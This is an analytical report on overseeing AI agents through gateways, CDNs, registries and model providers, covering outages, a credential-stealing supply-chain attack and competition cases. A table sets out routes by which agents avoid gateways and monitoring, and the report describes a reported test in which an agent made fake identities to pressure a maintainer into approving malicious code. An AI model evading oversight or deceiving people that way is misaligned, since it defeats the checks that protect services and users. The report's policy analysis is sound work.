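The share of new servers showing signs of AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein searched the first month of each project's history for signs such as a coding agent listed as co-author or a settings file for one. Claude accounted for 69% of the servers with such signs.

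A single trace of AI help is enough for a server to count, so the 62% includes servers that people mostly wrote themselves. But the method misses AI help that leaves no label. As a check, Stein ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on the documentation of 197 servers. It flagged 85, and Stein's method had found signs of AI help in only 24 of those. The detector examined documentation while Stein's method examined development history, so they could both be right when they disagree about a server.

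As software becomes easier to write, agents can more easily replace a blocked tool if the software was the scarce part. If a registry removes a web-scraping tool, for example, a coding agent might write a replacement the same day. An agent can also write a new program to call Stripe's API, but it still needs a Stripe account, and Stripe decides whether to accept its requests.

AI help could also undermine the census. An agent that writes a tool for one task and then discards it publishes nothing for researchers to count. Stein expects this method of monitoring to stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as needed.

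### What the download counts miss

The biggest gap is connectors that AI companies host. A Claude user who switches on a ready-made calendar connector downloads nothing from npm or PyPI. This kind of use seems to be growing very fast. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level, and more than doubled in August alone. The foundation, which promotes MCP, gives no starting number, so the figure shows rapid growth but not how large the hosted share is.

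Hosted connectors are easier to govern than downloaded ones because the AI company can see the user's request and the tool call, and can switch a connector off for everyone at once. The census leaves out hosted connectors, so it makes agents look harder to check than they are, at least the agents that ordinary users use through the big AI products.

Other omissions make outside control look easier than it is. The census doesn't cover tools that companies build for themselves, which outsiders may have no way to observe. Download counts also miss copies that a company stores and reuses, and a developer who sets up a fresh virtual machine every day may add a download each time.

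Downloads overrepresent programmers as well. Computing and mathematical occupations account for 92% of tool downloads in Stein's data, but only 30% of queries to Perplexity's Comet agent in an earlier study that Stein uses for comparison. Results about downloaded tools may therefore be of little use for understanding the shopping agents that Amazon is trying to keep out. The location data are also skewed towards Western users. About half of the PyPI downloads of servers with action tools came from the United States, around 20% from Western Europe and 5% from China.

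### A trial with the UK's financial authorities

Counting tools can warn regulators of a new activity before companies report it. Stein tested this in a trial with the UK's financial authorities, as part of a collaboration between the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. The model sorted servers by how far they let an agent go with a payment:

1. Look up information, such as past payments.
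2. Create a payment request or link, which somebody else must complete.
3. Pay through another company, such as PayPal.
4. Pay directly, for example by sending cryptocurrency.

Six human checkers agreed with the model's labels 83% of the time. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein also found a trend towards tools for direct cryptocurrency payments. Fewer firms can refuse these payments than can refuse a PayPal payment.

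The main benefit was speed. A tool for Coinbase wallets appeared on GitHub in January 2025 and an official version followed in April, but Coinbase didn't announce a wallet for agents on its website until the middle of the year. Such wallets had not yet appeared in surveys of regulated firms. A regulator could use the early signal to decide which companies to interview and what data to request.

The authorities could not tell from the trial how much money agents had moved, or whether any payment was harmful. A server that can send cryptocurrency may never do so. The monitoring also gave no one a way to stop a payment, so in Farrell and Newman's terms it provided a limited panopticon but no chokepoint.

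### How much web traffic comes from agents

Web traffic figures cover browser agents, which tool counts describe poorly, but most of these figures come from companies that sell bot protection. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that automated requests make up more than half of the traffic to its customers' sites, with AI agents the fastest-growing part.

Bots' share of web traffic depends heavily on which requests are counted. The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web* cites Cloudflare's figure of nearly 58% of requests for web pages. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), also using Cloudflare's data, puts bots at 35.5% of all web requests in the third quarter. The second figure is probably lower because a person's browser also loads the images and scripts on a page, which many bots skip.

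Two figures from Cloudflare data measure bot traffic, not the number of agents. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributed 57.4% of web traffic to "agentic bots", but the data behind that figure cover bots of every kind, and Cloudflare's chief executive called them "a bit messy". *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) reports that 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify in June 2026 were collecting data to train AI models.

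Agents that carry out tasks appear to have made well under 1% of web page requests in 2025. Cloudflare found that AI bots other than Google's main crawler made 4.2% of these requests that year. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* cites an analysis by the security company HUMAN, which found that agents performing tasks in a browser made up about 1.7% of its customers' AI-driven traffic. The estimate is crude because it combines figures from two different networks.

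The Next Web reports that traffic from agents that click, fill in forms and buy things rose by nearly 8,000% in a year, though from a tiny base. But the CDN Akamai saw agent traffic fall in nearly every industry after the shopping rush of late November 2025, while traffic from AI bots in general kept growing.

Weiss and colleagues also report that a single CDN, Cloudflare, sits in front of more than 20% of the web and 36% of the most-visited sites. A browser agent that visited websites at random would encounter Cloudflare about one time in five, and more often if it kept to popular sites. Cloudflare could block it only if Cloudflare identified the visitor as an agent and the site's owner wanted it blocked.

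### Which agents identify themselves

Bot detection systems count traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known pattern (Fortune, 2026), so they can miss agents that browse like people. The totals are therefore probably too low, and part of the reported growth may come from better detection.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent general-purpose agents as they stood at the end of 2025. The table gives the results relevant to recognition.

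| What the developer's documents show | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The agent signs its web requests cryptographically | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |
| The developer publishes a fixed name and IP addresses for the agent | 7 |
| The agent uses a Chrome-like name and addresses like those of home users | 6 |
| No clear statement on how the agent behaves on websites | 16 |
| No documented practice of telling people that they are dealing with AI | 21 |

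The researchers used public documents and emails with developers and did not test the agents. Only four companies sent substantive comments. A missing statement doesn't prove that an agent conceals its identity, and many of the 16 are business products that may seldom visit public websites. One product, Browser Use, advertises that it gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

Signing has since spread, and Google and Meta now sign some of their agents' requests. Cloudflare does not appear to have published the share of agent requests that carry a valid signature. That number would be much more useful for estimating coverage than the share of products that sign, since one popular agent may send more requests than the other 29 together.

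Cloudflare's definition of an agent also complicates the count. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker define it as automation acting for a person, usually in real time, which includes a chatbot that fetches one page to answer a question. An increase in "agent" traffic could therefore consist largely of reading, which is much less of a concern for a website's owner than a purchase or a post.

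In November 2026 Cloudflare added controls that let site owners set separate rules for each of the most popular personal agents, according to *See the agents, set the terms* (2026). Another feature, described in Cloudflare's *Changelog*, shows site owners when an AI assistant logs in or signs up and which account it is acting for. It doesn't cover other activity, and an assistant that Cloudflare doesn't recognise appears as ordinary traffic.

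An agent can also lose access because it is recognised. Since 15 September 2026, new websites on Cloudflare have by default blocked recognised agents from pages with advertisements. Owners can change the setting, but the default works against Cloudflare's stated aim of giving honest operators more access.

### How many organisations use a gateway

Inside a company, coverage depends on how many of its agents' tool calls go through the gateway. No independent survey seems to have measured this, and vendors' surveys mostly cover questions that are easier to answer.

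In December 2025, Stacklok, which sells software for managing MCP, surveyed 300 senior technical leaders at large companies (*State of Model Context Protocol in Software 2026*, 2026). It reported that nearly half of the software companies were using MCP in production, and 19% were using it broadly. These figures show how many companies might want a gateway, but not how many have one or how many of their agents bypass it.

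The *Enterprise MCP Adoption Report* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It tracked 20 company deployments, nine of which (45%) sent agents' requests through a central gateway. Four gave each user a list of tools with no central gateway, and the remaining seven used various other designs. Companies that publicise their systems are probably more organised than most, and 20 cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

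A gateway's log may not identify the agent. MCPProxy's *85.6% of Your Deployed Agents Don't Have Full IT Approval* (2026) cites a survey by another vendor, Gravitee, in which 45.6% of organisations said their agents shared API keys. A company that finds misconduct under a shared key may not know which agent to stop. MCPProxy's numbers deserve some caution because it sells a product for this problem and presents the 85.6% as a share of agents in the title but a share of organisations in the text.

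API platforms that require accounts have better data on agent activity. Fortune reports that agents' share of monthly API calls at the brokerage Alpaca rose from single digits in late 2025 to 30% in early 2026. A brokerage can limit the accounts that make these calls whether or not its customers use tool gateways.

### Ways around a checkpoint

An agent can bypass a checkpoint without anyone intending it to, because developers often choose whichever connection is easiest to set up. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 support MCP, but their developers often promote their own connectors over open MCP servers. A gateway that handles only MCP would not intercept calls made through those connectors.

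Agents also commonly use services through command-line tools, which let them type short text commands without an MCP server. Fortune reports that companies including Visa, Stripe, Coinbase and DoorDash have launched such tools for agents. Tyk's *Is MCP dead in 2026?* warns that an agent running these commands has all the user's permissions and leaves no standard log. Tyk sells gateways, and a company can restrict commands in other ways, but the problem is real because a gateway cannot log a call that never reaches it.

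| Route | What it avoids | Who could still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| A command-line tool or direct API call | The company's MCP gateway | The service behind the API |
| A browser | The API platform's registration and permissions | The website or its CDN, if it recognises the agent |
| A tool that works only on local files | Every outside company | Whoever administers the computer |
| A tool the agent writes itself | Registries and lists of approved tools | Any outside service the tool contacts |
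| A model on the owner's own computers | Monitoring by an AI company | Any outside service the agent contacts |

An agent that takes either of the first two routes avoids a relay but still has to reach the destination service. To trade shares, for example, it has to reach a broker, and the broker can refuse the trade however the request arrived. But as with an airline and its seats, the owner of a service has high coverage only of harm that requires that service.

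Services mostly control agents through accounts, which helps only if a banned user cannot easily open more. A test that the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 shows why checks on new accounts matter. In it, an agent created fake online identities and used them to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code.

Companies that supply models may be able to monitor more agent activity than any of these services, because an agent normally sends each step of its work to a model, including the steps it takes in a browser or with a tool it has just written. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents in the index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The main exceptions were agents from Chinese developers with their own models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could therefore observe or refuse much of the activity that gateways and API platforms miss, but they couldn't do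 this when an agent's owner downloads an open model and runs it privately.

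## The risks of concentrating control in a few intermediaries

Rules for AI agents are easiest to enforce when most agents depend on a few firms. One content delivery network, Cloudflare, sits in front of more than a fifth of the web, and three companies supply the models behind almost all the prominent agents. This concentration is also a risk to everyone else who relies on those firms. A fault in one of them can cut off thousands of businesses at once, and an attacker who breaks into one may find credentials for many other systems. A firm that sells its own agent can also use its position to keep rival agents out. Serious incidents of each kind have occurred since October 2025.

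### When a checkpoint breaks down

At 11:20 UTC on 18 November 2025, visitors to websites behind Cloudflare began to see error pages. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the failure to Bot Management, which scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. Bot Management reads a file of traits that help tell bots from people. After engineers changed the permissions on a database, the query that supplies this file began to return duplicate entries. The file normally had about 60 traits, and the software crashed when the duplicates pushed the file past the limit of 200.

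Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network, because bots change their tactics quickly. The fault therefore spread everywhere almost at once. At first only some of the database's machines produced bad files, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and Cloudflare's staff suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Prince called it Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019.

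The effect on a website depended on which version of Cloudflare's software handled its traffic. The newer version returned an error page. The older one kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites set to block bots turned away large numbers of people. Sites on the older version that didn't use the scores were unaffected.

A checkpoint for AI agents would have to either fail closed, blocking every request when it breaks, or fail open, letting every request through. If it failed closed, a fault lasting hours, like Cloudflare's, would stop every agent that depended on it, including any doing urgent work. If it failed open, nobody would be checking the agents during a fault, and attackers would have a reason to cause one.

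Cloudflare's customers also had trouble moving their sites to other providers during the outage. Most could not log in to change their settings, because the login page used Cloudflare's own test for telling human visitors from programs, which had failed too. Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025) includes advice to use more than one supplier for looking up web addresses, and to split applications so that one supplier's failure doesn't bring down the rest.

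A second outage, on 5 December 2025, lasted about 25 minutes. According to Cloudflare, it came from a change meant to protect customers against a newly discovered software flaw. The company then started a programme to make such changes safer and more gradual, and work under that programme caused the next big failure.

*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that a programming error cut off some customers who bring their own IP addresses to Cloudflare, which tells the rest of the internet how to reach those addresses. Engineers had automated the removal of addresses that customers no longer wanted there. The new program requested a list of the address blocks awaiting deletion but left one value blank. The server treated this as a request for every block, and the program began deleting them all. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn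 about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of those in the service. Tuber and Trumic say the incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, although their timeline of its effects, from 17:56 to 23:03, is an hour shorter.

One affected customer was Laravel, which hosts other companies' applications. Laravel (2026) reported that its service was unreachable for about three and a quarter hours while its own systems were working.

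Six hours of downtime is less than 0.1% of a year, and many websites would probably have more if they ran their own defences. The particular danger of a large intermediary is that many services fail together. A traveller whose agent cannot reach one airline can try another, unless both airlines use the same CDN.

### When a gateway's software steals the keys

A gateway needs credentials for the systems it connects to, which makes it a good target for thieves. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source AI gateway, mainly relays requests to models so that a company can use many suppliers' models through one program. It often runs on computers that also hold keys to other systems.

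The attackers, a group called TeamPCP, first compromised Trivy, an open-source security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own software, and through it obtained credentials for publishing LiteLLM's releases. On 24 March 2026 they put two malicious versions on PyPI, the registry for Python software. These versions searched the computers they ran on for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, then sent what they found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

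PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the roughly two and a half hours before the registry blocked the malicious versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI runs the registry, so its longer figure is probably more reliable.

The number of victims is less certain, because automated systems may download the same software many times. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reports estimates by two security firms that point to about 2,500 organisations. One firm also estimated that the attack may have exposed 434,000 pipelines, the automated systems that build and test software. The other firm found almost exactly that many files in an archive of stolen data, but only 118,829 of them came from pipelines. The 434,000 figure may therefore be a count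 of files.

One confirmed victim was Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the breach may have exposed sensitive company and user data. Removing the malicious software did not disable the stolen keys. TechRadar reported that an independent researcher found some still working nearly five months later, even though the organisation concerned said it had replaced them.

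The attack spread through copies of LiteLLM that companies installed themselves. It did not affect LiteLLM's hosted service or its official ready-to-run gateway, which was locked to specific versions of its components. An attack that broke into one central relay and took every customer's keys could be worse than this one. Some companies may not have known that they used LiteLLM, because other products, including agent frameworks and MCP servers, can install it as a component. A company that bought gateways from two suppliers for safety could find the same component in both.

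PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations automatically took the newest version. It recommends waiting a few days before installing new releases. This would have avoided the attack but can delay urgent security fixes. Credentials that expire within minutes or hours are also a good defence because a thief has little time to use them.

### When the gatekeeper sells its own agent

Meta's WhatsApp has an API that businesses use to message their customers. OpenAI, Microsoft and others used it to offer their chatbots inside the app. In October 2025 Meta changed the API's terms to exclude companies whose main service was AI. Once the ban took effect in January 2026, Meta AI was the only chatbot of this kind on WhatsApp, according to Thurrott's *EU Commission Orders Meta to Restore Free Access to Rival AI Chatbots*. Meta argued that chatbots strained systems it had built for businesses'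 customer messages.

A French AI company, a Spanish one and the developer of an assistant called Poke complained to the European Commission, GDN Online reports. The Commission opened an investigation in December, leaving out Italy to avoid overlapping with a case that Italy's competition authority had already started. That same month, the Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy.

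EU law lets the Commission order a company to stop a practice before the Commission has finished investigating it. Kirkwood (2026), in *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law*, explains that the case must be urgent and risk serious and irreparable damage to competition. In February the Commission announced that it intended to use this power, and in March Meta readmitted rival chatbots to WhatsApp, but for a fee. In April the Commission said it intended to order Meta to reinstate their access, and in June it gave the order (European Commission, 2026). Meta had five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, and must keep them until the Commission makes a final decision, according to Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants*.

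The order does not decide whether Meta broke the law, but the case helps in judging how well competition law might protect outside agents. The Commission treated a fee as serious enough to act on, so a rule that forbids only outright bans would be easy to evade by charging a fee instead. Delay is a bigger problem. Even under its procedure for urgent cases, the Commission took about six months from opening the investigation to issue the order. By then rivals had spent roughly two months shut out and three more facing a fee. A start-up whose only product is a WhatsApp assistant might not survive that, though a large company can.

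### Why large platforms resist outside agents

Amazon, which has its own shopping assistant, gave security as one reason for blocking Perplexity's. In *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that superplatforms also have a strong commercial reason to resist outside agents. They define a superplatform as the main way people reach many other companies' goods or information, such as Google for search or Amazon for shopping. Such a platform earns money by deciding what people see and selling the best positions, and it learns from what they click and buy. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable kettle ignores the advertisements and leaves the platform with less data on what the customer considered.

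A platform can respond by building its own agent, but that agent is of limited use for tasks that involve several companies, such as arranging a trip with a flight, a hotel and a taxi at the right time. The platform can also charge for its API or close it, but neither measure affects agents that operate the website like a person. Lin and colleagues therefore expect some platforms to consider sabotage, though they do not recommend it. A platform could, for example, hide material in a page to confuse agents without customers noticing.

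The commercial motive is convincing, and WhatsApp fits it well. The prediction of sabotage is much more speculative. Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, in September 2026, but it did so openly, with a message to the customer. Lin and colleagues also cite a fall in Google's share of the search market below 90%, but users switching to another search engine could have caused that. A platform may also gain from outside agents if they bring it sales. Lin and colleagues accept this, and describe sabotage as possible rather than inevitable. They expect the two sides to cooperate on delivering a service but compete to choose what the customer sees.

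### Agents that work for the user

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, worry about platforms controlling the agents people use. A platform agent would know its user's habits across shopping, work and conversation, and could steer the user towards whatever paid the platform best. Switching would be hard because a new agent would have to learn those habits from scratch.

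Kapoor and colleagues propose agent advocates, which would act only for their users, as a lawyer acts for a client. An advocate might run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. It could gather posts from several social networks into one feed without advertisements, or check whether a marketplace was favouring its own products. The researchers think advocates would require openly available models, because a company that supplies a closed model could later change its terms. They also want governments to fund computing power and to stop platforms from blocking these agents.

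However, a company that provides agents could also become a gatekeeper. Someone who asks an agent for a hotel may never see the hotels it rejected, and the company could sell places on the shortlist. Lin and colleagues warn that moving control from platforms to agent companies would not necessarily help users. They would judge an agent by whether its user can inspect how it ranks options and whether its maker discloses commissions and sponsors. Kapoor and colleagues admit that companies building agents to advocate for users would face the same temptations as platforms, and that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent will act in its user's interest.

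Loyalty to the user also does not protect anyone else. A loyal advocate makes a fraudster more effective, and if it runs on an open model on the fraudster's own computer, no AI company can observe it. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their proposal does not solve malicious use and might embolden malicious users. They suggest clearinghouses that would check transactions between agents, detect fraud and provide a remedy when something goes wrong.

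Clearinghouses would be powerful intermediaries too. Kapoor and colleagues think they would not turn into platforms, because each would have one narrow function. Card networks are a reason to doubt this. They also have a narrow function, yet pressure from payment firms changed which games Steam and itch.io sold.

### Open protocols and private judgement

*The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways the market could develop. In a "walled garden", a large company decides which businesses' agents can deal with its users' agents, as app stores decide which apps people can install. The company could filter out frauds, rate the businesses and insure users against an agent's mistakes, but it could also charge high fees and keep competitors out. In an open "web of agents", any agent could deal with any other. That would allow more competition, but companies and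 governments would first have to agree on standards, and users would still need a way to find businesses they could trust.

Cloudflare's programme for signed agents uses signatures that follow a proposed open standard, but Cloudflare decides who qualifies for its list. It has a conflict of interest, because it also sells bot protection and is developing a service that charges agents for access. Critics such as Perplexity therefore object to its position as an arbiter of agents' identities, though Perplexity had an obvious interest in objecting. A small developer may have little choice but to satisfy Cloudflare, because so many sites use its services.

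The main advantage of an open protocol is that one company's refusal need not be final. Letting companies rely on their own judgement is useful mainly because it is faster. Cloudflare updates its file of bot traits every few minutes, whereas the IETF's working group took almost a year after it was chartered to adopt a draft for signatures.

Judging by email, a protocol can stay open while a few companies keep much of the power. Anyone may run a mail server, but Google and Yahoo handle so many people's mail that their rules matter to nearly every large sender. Since 2024 both have required bulk senders to authenticate their messages and keep spam complaints low. The open standard lets a sender reach people at other providers without permission from Google or Yahoo, but few businesses could do without Gmail's users.

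### Limiting an intermediary's power

Interoperable credentials would make it easier for an agent to move from one gateway to another. Kapoor and colleagues propose that these credentials describe an agent's abilities and tools, and include an identifier that could be traced to a responsible person or company without naming them publicly. If many organisations could issue such credentials, no single organisation would decide who counted as legitimate. But a website could still refuse an agent with valid credentials, and hobbyists might no longer be able to run an agent without buying a credential. A stolen credential would also be more valuable if every gateway accepted it.

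Non-discrimination duties directly address platforms' refusal to admit agents. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that regulators could forbid platforms to block agents from the screens people use, and perhaps make them open an API to authorised agents. They compare this to net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Lin and colleagues would allow restrictions that address a demonstrable risk to security, privacy or reliability, but not ones that restrict competitors while exempting the platform's own agent. WhatsApp would be a hard case under that test, since Meta said it was protecting its systems. A regulator would need technical evidence of the strain on those systems, and would have to consider whether limiting the number of messages could have solved the problem.

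Penalizing platforms for unjustified refusals could also weaken enforcement, because they would admit more agents they have doubts about. The European rule for banks and payment firms is a reasonable model, because it still lets a bank refuse access when it suspects fraud. But the rule works partly because regulators license the payment firms first, and no one licenses AI agents.

Notice and appeal would help people whom an intermediary refuses by mistake. The intermediary would tell the agent's operator what it had refused and why, and someone other than the original decision-maker would review any complaint. This suits a closed account much better than a single refused tool call, which may no longer matter by the time anyone reviews it. Attackers can also use explanations to learn what a filter looks for. The law in the United States and Britain generally bars banks from telling customers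 that they have reported them for suspected money laundering, so banks could not always give full reasons. An intermediary could still state the general rule, name a contact and set a deadline for its answer. Even that would have helped the game developers on Steam and itch.io, since no payment company accepted responsibility for the decision.

Foundation-run standards prevent one company from rewriting a protocol to suit its own products. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, and the foundation's members include Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies can keep one another in check, but they also share some interests that small developers and the public may not. A foundation also controls only the text of a standard, not the businesses built on it. For instance, anyone can run a facilitator for x402, yet three facilitators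 handle most of its transactions.

### More routes and more ways round

Several competing gateways would reduce all three risks. Customers could switch when one failed, a breach at one would expose fewer keys, and no single company could shut an agent out. But anyone whose harmful call was refused by one gateway could also try another.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose each gateway is out of service 0.1% of the time, wrongly refuses 1% of harmless calls and correctly refuses 90% of harmful ones. Anyone who fails at one gateway tries the next, and the gateways fail and make mistakes independently. With *n* gateways, the chance of failing at all of them is the chance of failing at one, multiplied by itself *n* times:

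**chance of refusal everywhere = (chance of refusal at one gateway)ⁿ**

| Gateways to choose from | Time with every gateway down | Harmless calls that all refuse | Harmful calls that all refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 hours a year | 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 2 | 32 seconds a year | 1 in 10,000 | 81% |
| 3 | Under a second a year | 1 in a million | 73% |
| 5 | Under a second a year | 1 in 10 billion | 59% |

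In the formula for harm prevented, detection stays at 90%, but substitution rises from zero with one gateway to 10% with two and 34% with five. On these numbers, adding a second gateway seems worthwhile, because it almost eliminates outages and wrongful refusals while reducing the share of harmful calls stopped by only nine percentage points. Each further gateway benefits honest users much less but still helps attackers.

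Real gateways would not be independent. If two of them bought the same filter, they would make the same mistakes, so neither an honest user nor an attacker would gain much from the second. If both relied on Cloudflare, they could go down together. The example also assumes that all gateways are equally strict. An attacker who finds one that refuses nothing will get every call through. Such a gateway might well exist, since even the Daily Stormer soon found another network company to take it.

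Gateways could limit substitution by sharing a list of operators they have banned, as acquirers do with MATCH. But this would bring back part of the original problem, because an operator listed by mistake would lose access everywhere at once. A list limited to serious and well-documented cases, with a quick appeal, would do less damage than a list that included every gateway's suspicions, but it would also catch fewer operators.

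For a few dangerous actions, it might be better to require approval from two independent gateways instead of letting the user choose between them. With the same invented numbers, the two would stop 99% of harmful calls, but they would also refuse about 2% of harmless ones, and the service would be unavailable for about 17.5 hours a year. Those refusals and outages could be acceptable for a $100,000 transfer, but not for a five-cent data lookup.
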